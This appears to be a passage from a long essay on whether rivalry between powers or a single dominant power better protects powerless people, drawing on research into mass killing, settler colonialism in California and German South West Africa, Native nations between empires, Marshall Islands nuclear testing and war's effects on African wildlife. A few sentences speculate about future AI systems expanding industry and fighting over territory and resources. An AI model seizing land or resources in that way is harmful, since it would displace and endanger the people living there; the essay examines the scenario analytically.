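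Counts that divide wars into civil and interstate ones can also miss the wars that created empires and held them together. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) covers 193 cases of colonial war from 1816 to 2003. About three quarters of the states that fought in them targeted civilians, compared with less than a third of the states in interstate wars, and mass killing was nearly twice as frequent. The paper cites an estimate that wars of colonial expansion alone killed 25 to 30 million people, 95% of them civilians. These deaths are part of the harm done by unification, and a historian who starts the comparison once an empire is at peace leaves them out. However, rivalry between the colonial powers also drove some of the conquests, as they tried to take territory before their rivals did.

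Rivalry also causes deaths inside countries. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union armed both governments and rebels. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017) explain in *Does Warfare Matter* that this help let weak rebels wage guerrilla wars they could not otherwise have started, while the governments stayed stronger. When the help stopped, many of these wars could not continue. A researcher would count them as civil wars, and Valentino and colleagues found that mass killing was most likely in guerrilla wars. Rivalry was therefore at least part of the cause of some of the 50 killings.

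A foreign rival may make a government more violent at home even without sending weapons. Uzonyi (2018), in *Interstate rivalry, genocide, and politicide*, argues that long-running rivalries keep states under military tension, which makes their governments more willing to use mass killing against their own people. Research on this is fairly thin. *How do external territorial threats affect mass killing* (2019) notes that most scholars equate threats with armed conflict, and so overlook hostile neighbours who are not fighting.

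Another argument is that concentrated power is itself the danger. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel wrote that "absolute power kills absolutely", and several studies have found that autocracies commit more mass killings than democracies. In their draft, Esteban and colleagues found that autocracy was no longer a significant predictor once they controlled for the tendency of killings to persist from year to year and for some other differences between countries. In any case, autocracy is not the same as unification, since a continent can be divided among ten rival autocracies.

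The war counts support only the narrow conclusion that mass killing is a serious risk where a government shares a territory and an income with people who might take both from it. That can happen in an empire, and a rival power can make it more likely by arming those people. The argument does not depend on a national border. If several AI systems fought over the same territory and resources, their war could resemble a civil war more than a war between states.

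### Does ideology explain the killing better?

Many scholars would object that this approach overstates how much mass murderers calculate. The Nazi leadership killed Jewish workers during a severe labour shortage. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia killed teachers and doctors, whom any government trying to maximize its income would have kept alive. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) covers 126 internal wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during only 35 of them (28%), so a serious threat to the government cannot be the whole explanation. One of the risk factors in Harff's model is a ruling elite with an ideology that excludes part of the population.

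Esteban and colleagues reply that leaders may describe a killing in terms of race or revolution and still carry it out because they gain from it. They cite the sociologist Michael Mann, who wrote that "all cases of cleansing involve material interests" and that scholars should study power more than the disturbed minds of perpetrators. Esteban and colleagues ask whether rational calculation could produce mass killing, however the killers explained it.

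This is a reasonable defence of building the model, but a weak answer to the objection. Somebody profits from almost any large crime, but neighbours who move into the victims' houses did not necessarily cause the murders. The evidence that killings vary with oil income is a better answer, since there is no obvious reason why oil should make people more fanatical. But that evidence compares risk between countries, so ideology could still play a large part within each of them.

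*Discrimination, Genocide, and Politicide* (Uzonyi and Asal, 2019) distinguishes genocide, an attempt to eradicate a group that the killers regard as alien, from politicide, an attempt to remove a violent threat to the regime. In data from 1955 to 2005, discrimination against ethnic groups affected the chance of genocide but not of politicide. If the paper is right, the argument about rebels and oil money applies best to politicide, and a regime committed to genocide may kill people who are both useful and harmless. MacDonald's results for colonial wars are consistent with both motives, because colonial powers were more likely to target civilians when their opponents fought as guerrillas and when the powers saw those opponents as a different race.

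Ideology is also one of the model's starting assumptions. Its rulers care how much the 60 members of their own group receive, but not how much the other 40 do. Esteban and colleagues allow the groups to be divided by ethnicity, religion, race or class, and they take the division as given. In real countries, people have to be persuaded that such a division matters more than the village, trade or family they share with someone on the other side. If the rulers counted all 100 people as their own, killing would gain them nothing at any level of b, and the oil money would be for everyone to share.

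## People who are not needed and live on wanted land

Rulers who have no use for a powerless group may leave it alone until its members occupy or consume something the rulers want. Settlers who went overseas to farm, graze cattle or dig for gold usually wanted the land. The historian Patrick Wolfe's *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) distinguishes colonies by what the colonizers wanted. In some, such as British India, a few Europeans lived off the work of a native majority. In settler colonies, such as Australia, the newcomers stayed and built their own society on land they had taken.

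Wolfe argued that settler colonies tend to eliminate native societies. Settlers could free land by killing people, driving them away, confining them to reservations or bringing up their children as Europeans. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* denies that settler colonialism is simply a form of genocide. In Fiji, for example, native society managed to accommodate the invaders, though not without harm.

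He used racial categories in the United States as one illustration. Slaveholders owned the children of enslaved women, so more black people meant more property, and Americans came to treat anyone with an African ancestor as black. Native people had claims to land, so officials gained by treating people of mixed ancestry as less and less Native. The comparison is useful because the same country applied opposite rules to the two groups. But the strictest laws on African ancestry date from the early twentieth century, decades after slavery ended, so the demand for labour cannot be the whole explanation.

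Sai Englert, a lecturer at Leiden University, objects that settler colonies both eliminated and exploited native peoples, and sometimes moved from one to the other. In *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (Developing Economics, 2020), he names Algeria, South Africa and Mexico as settler colonies that grew mainly by exploiting native people. He thinks Wolfe's followers ignore such places because they don't fit the theory.

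According to Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, many scholars in the field count a place as a settler colony only if settlers eventually became the majority and gained independence, which limits the list largely to the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Because a colony qualifies only after the newcomers outnumber everyone else, it is partly true by definition that settler colonies replace native people. Following one place as the demand for labour and land changed is more informative.

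### California during and after the gold rush

In January 1848, when a carpenter found gold on the American River, California had perhaps 150,000 Native people and about 14,000 others. Mexican landowners relied on Native workers to herd their cattle and harvest their crops. In the first summer of the gold rush, about half the miners were Native, and many of them dug for ranchers who kept most of the gold. By 1860, after mass immigration, the state had about 380,000 inhabitants, few of them Native, and employers who needed miners or ploughmen could usually hire newcomers from Missouri, Chile or China.

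By 1873 only about 30,000 Native people were left in California, according to UCLA's *An American Genocide*, a summary of the historian Benjamin Madley's book. Newsweek's *California Slaughter* (2016) reports Madley's estimate that vigilantes, state militiamen and federal soldiers killed between 9,000 and 16,000 Native Californians, and probably many more, from 1846 to 1873. Wikipedia's *California genocide* lists other estimates, from under 2,000 to over 100,000. The highest would mean that disease and hunger caused almost none of the decline, so it probably includes deaths other than killings.

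By Madley's figures, direct killing accounts for roughly 8% to 13% of the loss of 120,000 people. USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* also lists disease, exposure, starvation, dislocation, abductions and forced labour. These causes are hard to separate from the violence, because a family that fled a militia into the mountains in winter might die of pneumonia, and nobody would count them among the killed.

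Much of the killing began with hunger. Mining filled the salmon streams with silt, and settlers' pigs and cattle ate the acorns and seeds that Native people lived on. Hungry people killed cattle, and ranchers took revenge on whichever village was nearest. The settlers' demand for land and gold had thus caused the hunger that made Native people look like a threat. Large-scale killing had mostly stopped by 1873, but people who had lost their land continued to die, and by 1900 only about 16,000 Native people were left.

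The state paid for part of the killing. In January 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect a war of extermination until the Indian race was extinct. Militia volunteers received wages and supplies, and the journalist Erin Blakemore reports, citing Madley, that the state spent about $1.7 million to kill up to 16,000 people. Vigilantes committed most of the killings that Madley could document, so the state spent far more on each killing by the militia than the $106 or so that these figures imply. Congress later repaid much of the money. A settler who wanted a valley cleared therefore paid very little towards it himself and had no reason to ask whether the valley was worth the expense.

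Federal negotiators tried another approach in 1851 and 1852, signing eighteen treaties that promised Native groups several million acres of reservations. California's politicians protested that the land was too valuable, and the US Senate rejected all eighteen.

### Forced labour in the same state

In April 1850, less than a year before Burnett's speech, California had passed an Act for the Government and Protection of Indians. It let a white person obtain custody of a Native child and keep the child's earnings until the age of 18 for boys and 15 for girls. A court could convict a Native adult of vagrancy on a white man's word and hire him out to the highest bidder for up to four months. White employers could also pay a convicted man's fine and make him work it off. No court could convict a white man on a Native person's testimony, so a worker who had been cheated or kidnapped had little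 chance of proving it. The legislature extended the law to more people and longer terms in 1860, then repealed the custody provisions in 1863.

According to Wikipedia, settlers forced between 10,000 and 27,000 Native people to work for them, including 4,000 to 7,000 children. Some kidnappers killed parents to take and sell their children.

Settlers in California both exploited and eliminated native people, under laws passed by the same legislature, and the demand for child labour itself caused murders. California therefore does not fit a theory in which settlers eliminate native people instead of exploiting them. This supports Englert, although in California the two happened at the same time rather than by turns.

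But Wolfe better explains why the population collapsed. A rancher who needed a Native herdsman had a reason to keep that man alive, but no reason to let his village keep its valley. Immigrants could also do the herdsman's work, but nothing could replace the valley. Wolfe's supporters could add that forced labour helped to eliminate Native societies, since a child who grew up working in a settler's kitchen was unlikely to return and claim the family's land. This is a fair point, but if killing people and putting them to work both count as elimination, it is hard to imagine a settler colony that would refute the theory.

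California is also an extreme case. The historians Robert Hine and John Faragher, quoted by Newsweek, called it "the clearest case of genocide in the history of the American frontier". It shows how little people's labour protected them from settlers who wanted their land when other workers could replace them, but not how often settlers committed genocide.

### The extermination order in German South West Africa

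Native labour was harder to replace in German South West Africa, now Namibia, where only a few thousand settlers lived. The Herero herded cattle in the centre of the country, on pastures the settlers wanted. In January 1904 they rose against German rule and killed more than a hundred settlers and soldiers.

In August General Lothar von Trotha tried to surround the Herero near the Waterberg plateau. They broke through and fled into the Omaheke desert, where many died of thirst. Some historians think Trotha drove them there on purpose. Bachmann (2018), in *Genocidal Empires*, disagrees, because German officers lost men trying to stop the breakout and in their diaries treated it as a failure. But he has no doubt that Trotha wanted to destroy the Herero as a people.

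In the order reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trotha’s Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*, Trotha declared that the Herero were no longer German subjects and had to leave the country. He wrote that his soldiers would shoot any Herero they found inside the border, "with or without a gun, with or without cattle". In an addition for the troops, he told them to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run, and said he expected his soldiers to take no more male prisoners. On the morning of 3 October his men hanged some captured Herero, read the order to the other prisoners and released them with copies.

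Bachmann thinks Trotha gave the order mainly to impress Berlin and hide his own failure. Fewer than 1,500 soldiers had to close off about 250 kilometres of desert edge, and they had already been killing prisoners for weeks. Even so, the army controlled some of the waterholes, so people who fled from it could die without anyone shooting them.

Trotha knew the economic argument against exterminating the Herero. In a diary entry quoted in The Namibian's *German general Von Throtha’s order for the Ovaherero extermination*, he noted that the governor and some old residents of the colony regarded them as "necessary labour material". He preferred that they perish rather than infect his soldiers and use up their food and water. Their deaths would deprive the colony's future employers of workers, but Trotha would have had to feed the prisoners right away.

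### Why Berlin withdrew the order

General Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff, approved of Trotha's aim. In November he wrote to Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow that only the extermination or enslavement of one side could contain the racial hatred, and that enslavement was not then feasible. He also thought Trotha had too few soldiers to exterminate the Herero.

Bülow persuaded the Kaiser to overrule Trotha in December. South African History Online credits weeks of pressure from the German parliament, and German History in Documents and Images mentions a public outcry. Bachmann rejects both explanations, because no newspaper published the order until a year later. He also denies that farmers caused the reversal by lobbying for their labour supply. The colony's newspapers did complain that Trotha's way of fighting was destroying the workforce and the cattle, but Trotha responded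 by cutting off their information.

The dates support Bachmann about the parliament and the public, but the need for labour could have mattered without any lobbying. Bülow told the Kaiser that the order violated Christian principles, could not be carried out, would deprive the colony's farms and mines of workers and would disgrace Germany abroad. There is no good way to tell how much each argument counted. The need for labour was probably one of several reasons for withdrawing the order, but it had much more influence on what happened to the people who then surrendered.

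The German army put Herero prisoners in camps and made them work, often on railways and harbours. By February 1906 the camps held about 13,000 Herero and Nama, another people who had rebelled, and only about a quarter of the prisoners were men. By the army's own count, nearly half of all prisoners had died by March 1907. Those who used the prisoners' labour lost little when a worker died, as with the Soviet prisoners of 1941. Bachmann argues that the genocide took place in these camps rather than during the fighting. Many historians say about 80% of the Herero died in all, though he considers such estimates futile because nobody had counted the Herero before the war.

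The government also confiscated the Herero's land. From 1907 it required nearly all Africans in the centre and south of the colony to carry passes, which helped employers find and keep workers. In about three years, German policy moved from elimination to exploitation, as Englert would expect. Once people had lost their land and the means to fight for it, the need for labour again became a reason to keep them alive.

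### What the Nama could bargain with

The Nama of the south fought on in small groups that knew the waterholes. For years, several hundred of them kept 14,000 German soldiers busy. One group, the Bondelswarts, got much better terms than the Herero.

| | Herero who surrendered | Bondelswarts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise | Their lives, unless the Germans judged them guilty of crimes | Recognition as "free men" |
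| Land | Lost | Their traditional pastures around Warmbad |
| Livestock | Lost | Part of their goats |
| Where they went | Camps and forced labour | Their own settlements, but with passes |

The new governor, Friedrich von Lindequist, opposed these terms because he wanted the tribe to stop existing as an organized group, but the Kaiser accepted them. An officer had promised other Nama leaders freedom if they surrendered. Lindequist rejected that agreement, and the army imprisoned them on Shark Island, a cold, windswept rock whose camp had the worst reputation of all.

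The Bondelswarts' ability to fight back protected them because the Germans could not easily catch them, which is consistent with the model of mass killing. But their land was also drier and worth less than the Herero's, so the Germans gave up less by leaving them on it.

A nearby rival empire also saved some lives. Samuel Maherero, the Herero leader, reached British Bechuanaland. In 1905 a German officer found about a thousand refugees there with no cattle or income, some of whom planned to look for work in the Transvaal mines. By 1906 more than 2,000 others had reached the Cape Colony, whose authorities fed them and sent Germany the bill. The British had not encouraged the revolt and did not need the Herero as allies, but they did not want Herero pastures either.

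### Native nations between empires

Rival empires in eastern North America wanted more from Native nations than their land. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes relations around the Great Lakes between 1650 and 1815. France claimed an enormous territory there, but in the 1750s New France had perhaps 60,000 colonists, while the British colonies had more than a million. The French needed Native hunters for the fur trade and Native fighters against the British, and they were too weak to compel either. The Native nations wanted guns, cloth, metal tools and someone to settle their quarrels.

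White argues that because neither side could get its way by force, they worked out customs that belonged to neither. One such custom dealt with murder. French law required the killer's death, while many Native nations customarily compensated the victim's family with goods or a captive. Sometimes the killer's people handed him over, and the French governor pardoned him at their request. The nations called the governor their father, but they expected a father to be generous, not to give orders.

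After France lost the Seven Years' War, Native nations could no longer turn to it as an alternative to Britain. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, saw no reason to keep winning their friendship with gifts, so he cut back the gifts and restricted gunpowder. In 1763 many of the nations went to war and captured most of the British forts in the region. At Fort Pitt, British officers gave Delaware visitors blankets from a smallpox hospital, though it is uncertain whether these infected anyone. Amherst later recommended using infected blankets too. But Britain also restored the gifts and forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. Without the rivalry between Britain and France, the nations had lost much of their value as allies, but they were still dangerous enough to bargain.

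A nation's warriors were valuable to one empire because they threatened its rival. When that empire left, the warriors lost this value but were still a threat to the empire that remained.

### The price of being an ally

The empires also brought their wars to Native land, and they did not always defend the Native allies they relied on. During the American Revolution, most of the Six Nations of the Iroquois fought for Britain, and in 1779 an American army burned about forty of their towns and the crops around them. When Britain made peace in 1783, it ceded the region to the United States in a treaty that did not mention its Native allies. In 1794, Native warriors retreating from American troops at Fallen Timbers reached a British fort, but its commander kept the gates shut because he did not want another war.

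After the War of 1812, Native nations lost most of their remaining leverage. British negotiators asked for a permanent Native territory between Canada and the United States but dropped the demand. The peace treaty required the return of the nations' pre-war possessions, but nobody enforced it. Spain agreed to give up Florida in 1819. Meanwhile, cotton planters wanted the fertile land of the southern nations.

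Helping the winner gave little protection. In 1814 Andrew Jackson forced the Creeks to surrender more than 20 million acres, much of it from Creeks who had fought on his side. Cherokee warriors had fought for him too. In 1830, as president, he signed the Indian Removal Act, which authorized him to exchange eastern land for land west of the Mississippi. The act passed the House by only a few votes, after many churches petitioned against it. The army forced out about 16,000 Cherokees in 1838, and perhaps a quarter of them died.

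The loss of land has other explanations besides the end of rivalry. Between 1800 and 1830 the population of the United States grew from 5 million to 13 million, cotton became far more profitable, and the trade in furs and deerskins declined in the east. Rivalry had slowed the loss of land and improved its terms, but had never stopped it. Americans took most of Ohio in 1795, while British troops still held forts nearby.

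White's critics give the empires less credit for the nations' position. Heidi Bohaker argues that kinship networks held the Great Lakes peoples together without French help. Kathleen DuVal found that nations in the Arkansas valley were strong enough to make newcomers adapt to their terms. If this was common, some of the leverage that seems to come from rivalry between empires came from the nations' own strength, and a weaker people would have gained less from having two empires nearby.

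Brett Rushforth shows that rivalry could also hurt nations outside an alliance. France wanted peace with the Fox, but its Native allies did not. These allies captured Fox people and gave them to the French as slaves, which helped ruin the chances of peace. The French eventually tried to destroy the Fox, and in 1730 the French and their allies killed hundreds of Fox people who were fleeing a siege in Illinois.

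### Nothing to offer either side

People who refused to fight for anyone were in even greater danger. The Delawares who lived at the Moravian mission of Gnadenhutten, in Ohio, were Christian pacifists, so neither the British nor the Americans had a use for them. In 1781 Native allies of the British suspected them of helping the Americans and forced them to leave. Some returned for the corn they had left in the fields. In March 1782 Pennsylvania militiamen accused them of helping the British and killed 96, more than a third of them children.

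If one power ruled everywhere, these people would escape wars between rivals but would have no rival to flee to. They could expect no gifts, guns or treaties from competing powers, whose rivalry might help them only by giving them a border to flee across. The Herero refugees survived because they crossed into territory whose rulers tolerated them and did not want what they had left behind. If every power wanted more land, as AI systems might if they kept expanding their industry, crossing a border would only postpone the problem.

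The Beothuk of Newfoundland lived near two rival empires for more than two centuries and had little to offer either. They rarely traded with Europeans, partly because they could collect nails and other iron from fishing stations left empty in winter. Britain and France fought over the island, but neither sought the Beothuk as allies. As long as most fishermen went home each autumn, the Beothuk kept enough of the coast to live on. During the eighteenth century more English settlers stayed all year and took over the salmon rivers and sheltered bays. The Beothuk retreated inland, away from much of their food, and died from hunger, tuberculosis and attacks by settlers. In 1769 the governor made killing them a crime, but he did not give them back the coast. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829.

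## Bystanders to rivalry: islanders at test sites and animals in war zones

The people of Rongelap, a coral atoll in the Marshall Islands, mattered to neither side in the Cold War. Neither side needed their labour or had plans for their land, and a few dozen people could not threaten anyone. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, 110 miles to the west, and radioactive ash fell on the islanders for hours. The exposure made them ill, as a side effect of American rivalry with the Soviet Union.

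### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

Makhijani (2025), in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, counts 67 American tests there between July 1946 and August 1958. Their combined yield was 108.5 megatons, equivalent to one Hiroshima bomb every day for 20 years. Greenpeace Germany paid for the report, but its main figures come from American government records. Makhijani (2022), in *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, breaks down the total by location.

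| Place | Tests | Force in megatons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bikini | 23 | 76.8 |
| Enewetak | 43 | 31.7 |
| Stratosphere, north-east of Enewetak | 1 | less than 0.01 |

The people of Bikini had to leave because the navy wanted their atoll. After church one Sunday in February 1946, Commodore Ben Wyatt asked them to give it up for the good of mankind, and their leader, Juda, answered that everything was in God's hands. The government had chosen the site a month earlier. The navy moved 167 people to Rongerik, a much smaller atoll, where they were starving within months. In 1948 it moved them to Kili, an island with no lagoon to fish in. Some went home in the early 1970s but had to leave again in 1978 because they had absorbed too much radioactive caesium from their food.

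The navy also moved about 140 people from Enewetak to Ujelang in December 1947. They returned in 1980, but *Marshall Islands Chronology* records that 100 of them left a year later because there was not enough food.

The 1954 Bravo explosion harmed people on islands the military had not asked to use. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, and the wind carried the fallout east over 64 people on Rongelap and 18 on nearby Ailinginae. Many of them vomited, suffered skin burns and lost their hair. The military flew 28 of its own men off Rongerik the next day and evacuated the people of Rongelap the day after.

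The unexpected size of the explosion is only part of the explanation. After the first atomic test in 1945, the army's chief of radiological safety recommended that nobody live within 150 miles of another bomb that size, and Rongelap was closer to Bikini than that. In 1946 the navy temporarily moved the people of Rongelap away before two explosions of about 20 kilotons, but in 1954 it left them at home for an explosion it expected to be more than 200 times as powerful. Moving 82 people for a few weeks would have cost little compared with the test, so even slight regard for them, such as the navy had shown in 1946, should have been enough to protect them.

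Some Marshallese suspect that the United States exposed them on purpose. The documents Makhijani quotes support a narrower charge, about what happened after the exposure. In 1956 advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, discussed Utrik, another atoll hit by Bravo's fallout. Its people had already gone home. The advisers called Utrik by far the most contaminated place in the world and wanted urine samples to learn how much radiation people absorb from living there. The islanders were now useful as a source of data, but this gave the advisers no reason to move them somewhere safer.

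### What the fallout did to people's health

Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland, so researchers looked there first. In *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007) examined 3,709 Marshallese born before the Bravo test, about 60% of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers. A cancer caused by fallout looks like any other, so nobody can say which of the 30 the tests caused.

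Estimates of the total harm are therefore based on radiation doses. American government scientists have estimated between 170 and 500 extra cancers. The lower figure is for a population of about 25,000, who would have had about 10,600 cancers without the fallout, so the increase is only 1.6%. But the fallout fell unevenly. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks from Exposure to Regional Radioactive Fallout* (Land, Bouville and colleagues, 2010) estimates that it accounts for about 55% of all cancers among the 82 people on Rongelap and Ailinginae.

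According to Makhijani, even people on the atolls that officials class as having low exposure received an average thyroid dose of 270 milligrays, compared with 170 for people evacuated from Pripyat after the Chernobyl accident. Many Marshallese women have also reported stillbirths and babies with severe deformities. Makhijani considers it plausible that radiation caused some of these, but nobody has carried out the countrywide study that could settle the question.

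### What the arms race added

The United States had no nuclear rival until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. By then the United States had carried out five tests in the Marshall Islands, which Charles Sturt University's *U.S. Nuclear Testing Program in the Marshall Islands* lists as airdrop, underwater and tower explosions. Their combined yield was about 0.15 megatons. More than 99% of the explosive force of the American tests in the islands came after the Soviet test.

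President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb five months after that test. A country without rivals might have built one eventually, but it would have had little reason to hurry through 19 explosions of more than a megaton by 1958. The arms race also made it harder to act on warnings. In April 1948 a rear admiral had concluded that the Marshall Islands mostly did not have suitable weather for a test site, because winds could carry fallout in unintended directions. (Oddly, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Marshall Islands* names stable weather as one reason for choosing them.)

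Rivalry does not fully explain the harm to bystanders. The people of Bikini lost their home while the United States was the only country with the bomb. Kilon Bauno, a Bikinian elder, recalled the Americans saying that they needed the tests to keep other nations under control. A power may prepare for rivals it does not yet have, so unification would have spared Bikini only if American leaders had expected it to last.

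The choice of site also depended on who had influence in Washington. The Cove's *Facts and figures*, from an Australian Army website, notes that the islands allowed large explosions without immediate risk to major American cities. From 1951 the United States also tested bombs above ground in Nevada, where people in the nearest towns could vote, but those explosions totalled only about one megaton.

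### What law and public pressure changed

The Marshallese had legal protection on paper. In 1947 the United Nations made the United States trustee of the islands, with a duty to protect the inhabitants' health and guard them against losing their land. In April 1954, a few weeks after Bravo, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, or at least make them safer. The United Nations recommended more precautions, but the tests continued for another four years.

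Governments paid more attention when people they depended on complained. Bravo's ash had also fallen on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died. This caused outrage in Japan, which the United States wanted as an ally. Tests in several countries were spreading radioactive strontium around the world, and researchers found it in children's bodies, according to IPPNW, an international association of physicians against nuclear war. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again in 1961, the United States soon followed, and in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that allowed tests only underground.

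The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty helped islanders without ending the arms race, so rival powers can agree to stop exposing bystanders while they continue to compete. But these rivals had a special reason to agree, because their own voters' children were drinking contaminated milk. France did not sign. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* reports that France carried out 41 atmospheric tests there between 1966 and 1974, and estimates that they account for 2.3% of the lifetime risk of the most common thyroid cancers in French Polynesia.

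Compensation came late and fell far short of what a tribunal judged fair. In 1986, the Marshall Islands became independent under an agreement with the United States, which provided $150 million for a compensation fund. A tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion, mostly for damage to land, but the fund ran out after paying a small part of it. The Marshallese government asked for more money in 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* (2005) describes, but Congress did not cover the unpaid awards.

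Rivalry between the United States and China has since given the islands some leverage. The Diplomat's *Ashes of Death* (2024) argues that Washington now needs to settle these grievances because it wants influence in the Pacific. In 2024 Congress approved a renewed agreement with the islands that includes about $700 million for a trust fund, which can help communities affected by the tests. The islanders gained once Washington wanted something from them. Competition with China probably made Congress more generous, although the United States also wants to keep its missile range on Kwajalein.

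### War and large animals in Africa

Animals cannot petition the United Nations or offer anyone a missile range, so their treatment in war is the nearest test of what happens to bystanders with no leverage. In *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, Daskin and Pringle (2022) begin with two plausible expectations. War should increase hunting, because people are hungry and nobody enforces the law, but it should slow land clearing, because the economy shrinks and people flee.

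Their 2018 study in *Nature* measured the net effect of war on large plant-eating mammals, such as elephants and antelopes, in African protected areas from 1946 to 2010. Daskin searched nearly 500 sources for places where someone had counted the same species in at least two different years. According to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018), this produced a sample of 253 animal populations, from 36 species in 126 protected areas across 19 countries. The study compared how fast each population grew or shrank with how often there was fighting in the area.

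According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elephants, lions and other wild animals are exquisitely sensitive* (2018), even a small clash counted if it killed at least one person and was part of an organized conflict that killed at least 25 people that year. By this measure, 71% of Africa's protected areas had some conflict during the period.

Populations in peaceful areas were roughly stable, but one year of conflict in every two to five decades was enough to start a decline. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that each additional 10% in the frequency of conflict added about 2% to the yearly rate of decline. If that effect is linear, a herd of 1,000 that is stable in peacetime would shrink as follows.

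| Years with conflict, out of ten | Decline per year | Animals left after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2% | about 820 |
| 3 | 6% | about 540 |
| 5 | 10% | about 350 |

Daskin and Pringle think that war mostly harmed animals by disrupting livelihoods and weakening the institutions that protected them. Rangers lost their pay or fled, and hungry people and ivory traders moved in. Direct killing by weapons fits the results poorly. If shells and crossfire had been the main cause, the number of people who died in the fighting should have made a difference to animal populations, but it made no detectable difference. Nor did drought, mining or the size of the protected area. Beyers, Hart and colleagues (2011) report in *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* that elephant numbers in Congo's Okapi Reserve fell by nearly half around the time of the civil war. They blame lawlessness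 and the collapse of institutions.

Wars may break out where governments are already too weak to protect wildlife, in which case weak government would cause both the fighting and the decline. The study found no detectable effect of corruption, but a corruption index captures only part of a government's weakness. The data are also uneven, because biologists prefer to work in safe places. In a widely used database of wildlife counts, 81% of the data on Africa's large mammals come from five countries. The link between conflict and decline is therefore fairly well established, but the explanation is less certain.

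Animal populations have grown during some wars and shrunk during others, sometimes within one country. Princeton Alumni Weekly mentions that animals became more numerous in Cambodia's rainforests during conflict, while Daskin and Pringle's review says that decades of war wiped out elephants and two kinds of deer in the country's east. In Zimbabwe, elephants multiplied during the war of the 1970s, apparently because the bush was too dangerous even for poachers.

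### Where peace did the damage

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army, held large parts of the Colombian Amazon for decades, then signed a peace agreement with the government in 2016. *Deforestation in Colombian protected areas increased during post-conflict periods* compares forest loss in 39 protected areas in the three years before and after the conflict ended. The rate of loss rose by 177%, with increases in 31 of the 39 areas. The protected areas lost 330 square kilometres more forest than before, and the land around them lost 686 square kilometres more.

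The guerrillas had protected trees mainly for cover, not conservation. Daskin and Pringle report that militias required people to leave up to 30% of the forest standing. *Scenarios of land use and land cover change in the Colombian Amazon* adds that the armed presence of FARC held back cattle ranching and crops. When its fighters left, ranchers, miners and land speculators arrived before the government could control them. The peace agreement also opened some forest to farming and to people the war had displaced.

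This comparison has no control group, so something else, such as a rise in cattle prices, could explain part of the increase. But several parks with especially sharp increases were in the Amazon region, where FARC had controlled vast areas, which supports the link with its departure. Peace is less destructive where someone can keep ranchers out of a park. *Incentives are effective but insufficient to halt smallholder deforestation* attributes Colombia's record loss of 219,000 hectares of forest in 2017 to the lack of authority that the guerrillas left behind. The yearly loss fell by 10.1% in 2018, which *The Unintended Impact of Colombia’s Covid-19 Lockdown on Forest Fires* attributes to joint efforts by the authorities, environmental organizations and local communities.

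Daskin and Pringle judge that the war also harmed Colombia's forests overall. Areas with minerals, or with land suitable for cattle or coca, lost trees during the fighting. They also cite a study of the tropics between 1992 and 2015, which found two to four times as much forest loss in places with conflict as in peaceful ones. However, that study did not account for how many people lived nearby or how easily they could reach the forest.

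Korea is a clearer example of conflict keeping people out. The 1953 armistice created a demilitarized zone between North and South, 248 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide. South Korea also restricts access to a wider strip behind it. *Application of a Drone Magnetometer System to Military Mine Detection* attributes the zone's well-preserved nature to military limits on development, and mentions an unofficial estimate of a million landmines. Rare cranes, black bears and a wild goat called the Amur goral live there, on land that would otherwise probably have become farms, roads and suburbs.

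The Korean Demilitarized Zone became a refuge for wildlife because the fighting stopped but the hostility continued. Its hills were a battlefield until 1953, and if war resumed, it would be fought there with far more powerful weapons.

### Destruction and delay

Rivalry thus affects bystanders in two opposite ways. Fighting destroys what they live on, but it can also delay farms, mines and roads that would have displaced them. A simple calculation shows how to weigh these effects. Let g be the share of a habitat that development removes each year when one power is in secure control, and r the share it removes each year under rivalry. Fighting takes place in a share w of all years, and each year of fighting destroys a share d. Ignoring recovery, rivalry does less harm if

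r + w × d < g

As an invented example, suppose that development under a single power clears 3% of a forest each year, a hostile border reduces this to 1%, and a year of fighting destroys 10%. If rivals fight in one year out of ten, the forest loses about 2% a year, so its animals are better off than under a single power. If they fight in three years out of ten, the forest loses about 4% a year, and the animals are worse off.

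How rivalry affects bystanders depends largely on whether rivals keep each other off the land or race to use it. In Korea neither army will let the other build in the zone, so r is close to zero. But rivals that compete in industrial output may clear land faster than a single power would. If r rises to 4% in the example, rivalry is worse for the forest even without any fighting. AI systems that needed mines and power stations to keep up with each other would compete in this way, so bystanders could expect little benefit from delay.

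Rivalry had hardly any development to delay in the Marshall Islands. Nobody was planning to build factories on Rongelap, so g was close to zero and the arms race could only make things worse. The danger also spread much further than it does in most African wars, where poachers have to travel to the animals they kill. Fallout from the Bravo test reached people on Utrik, about 300 miles from the explosion.

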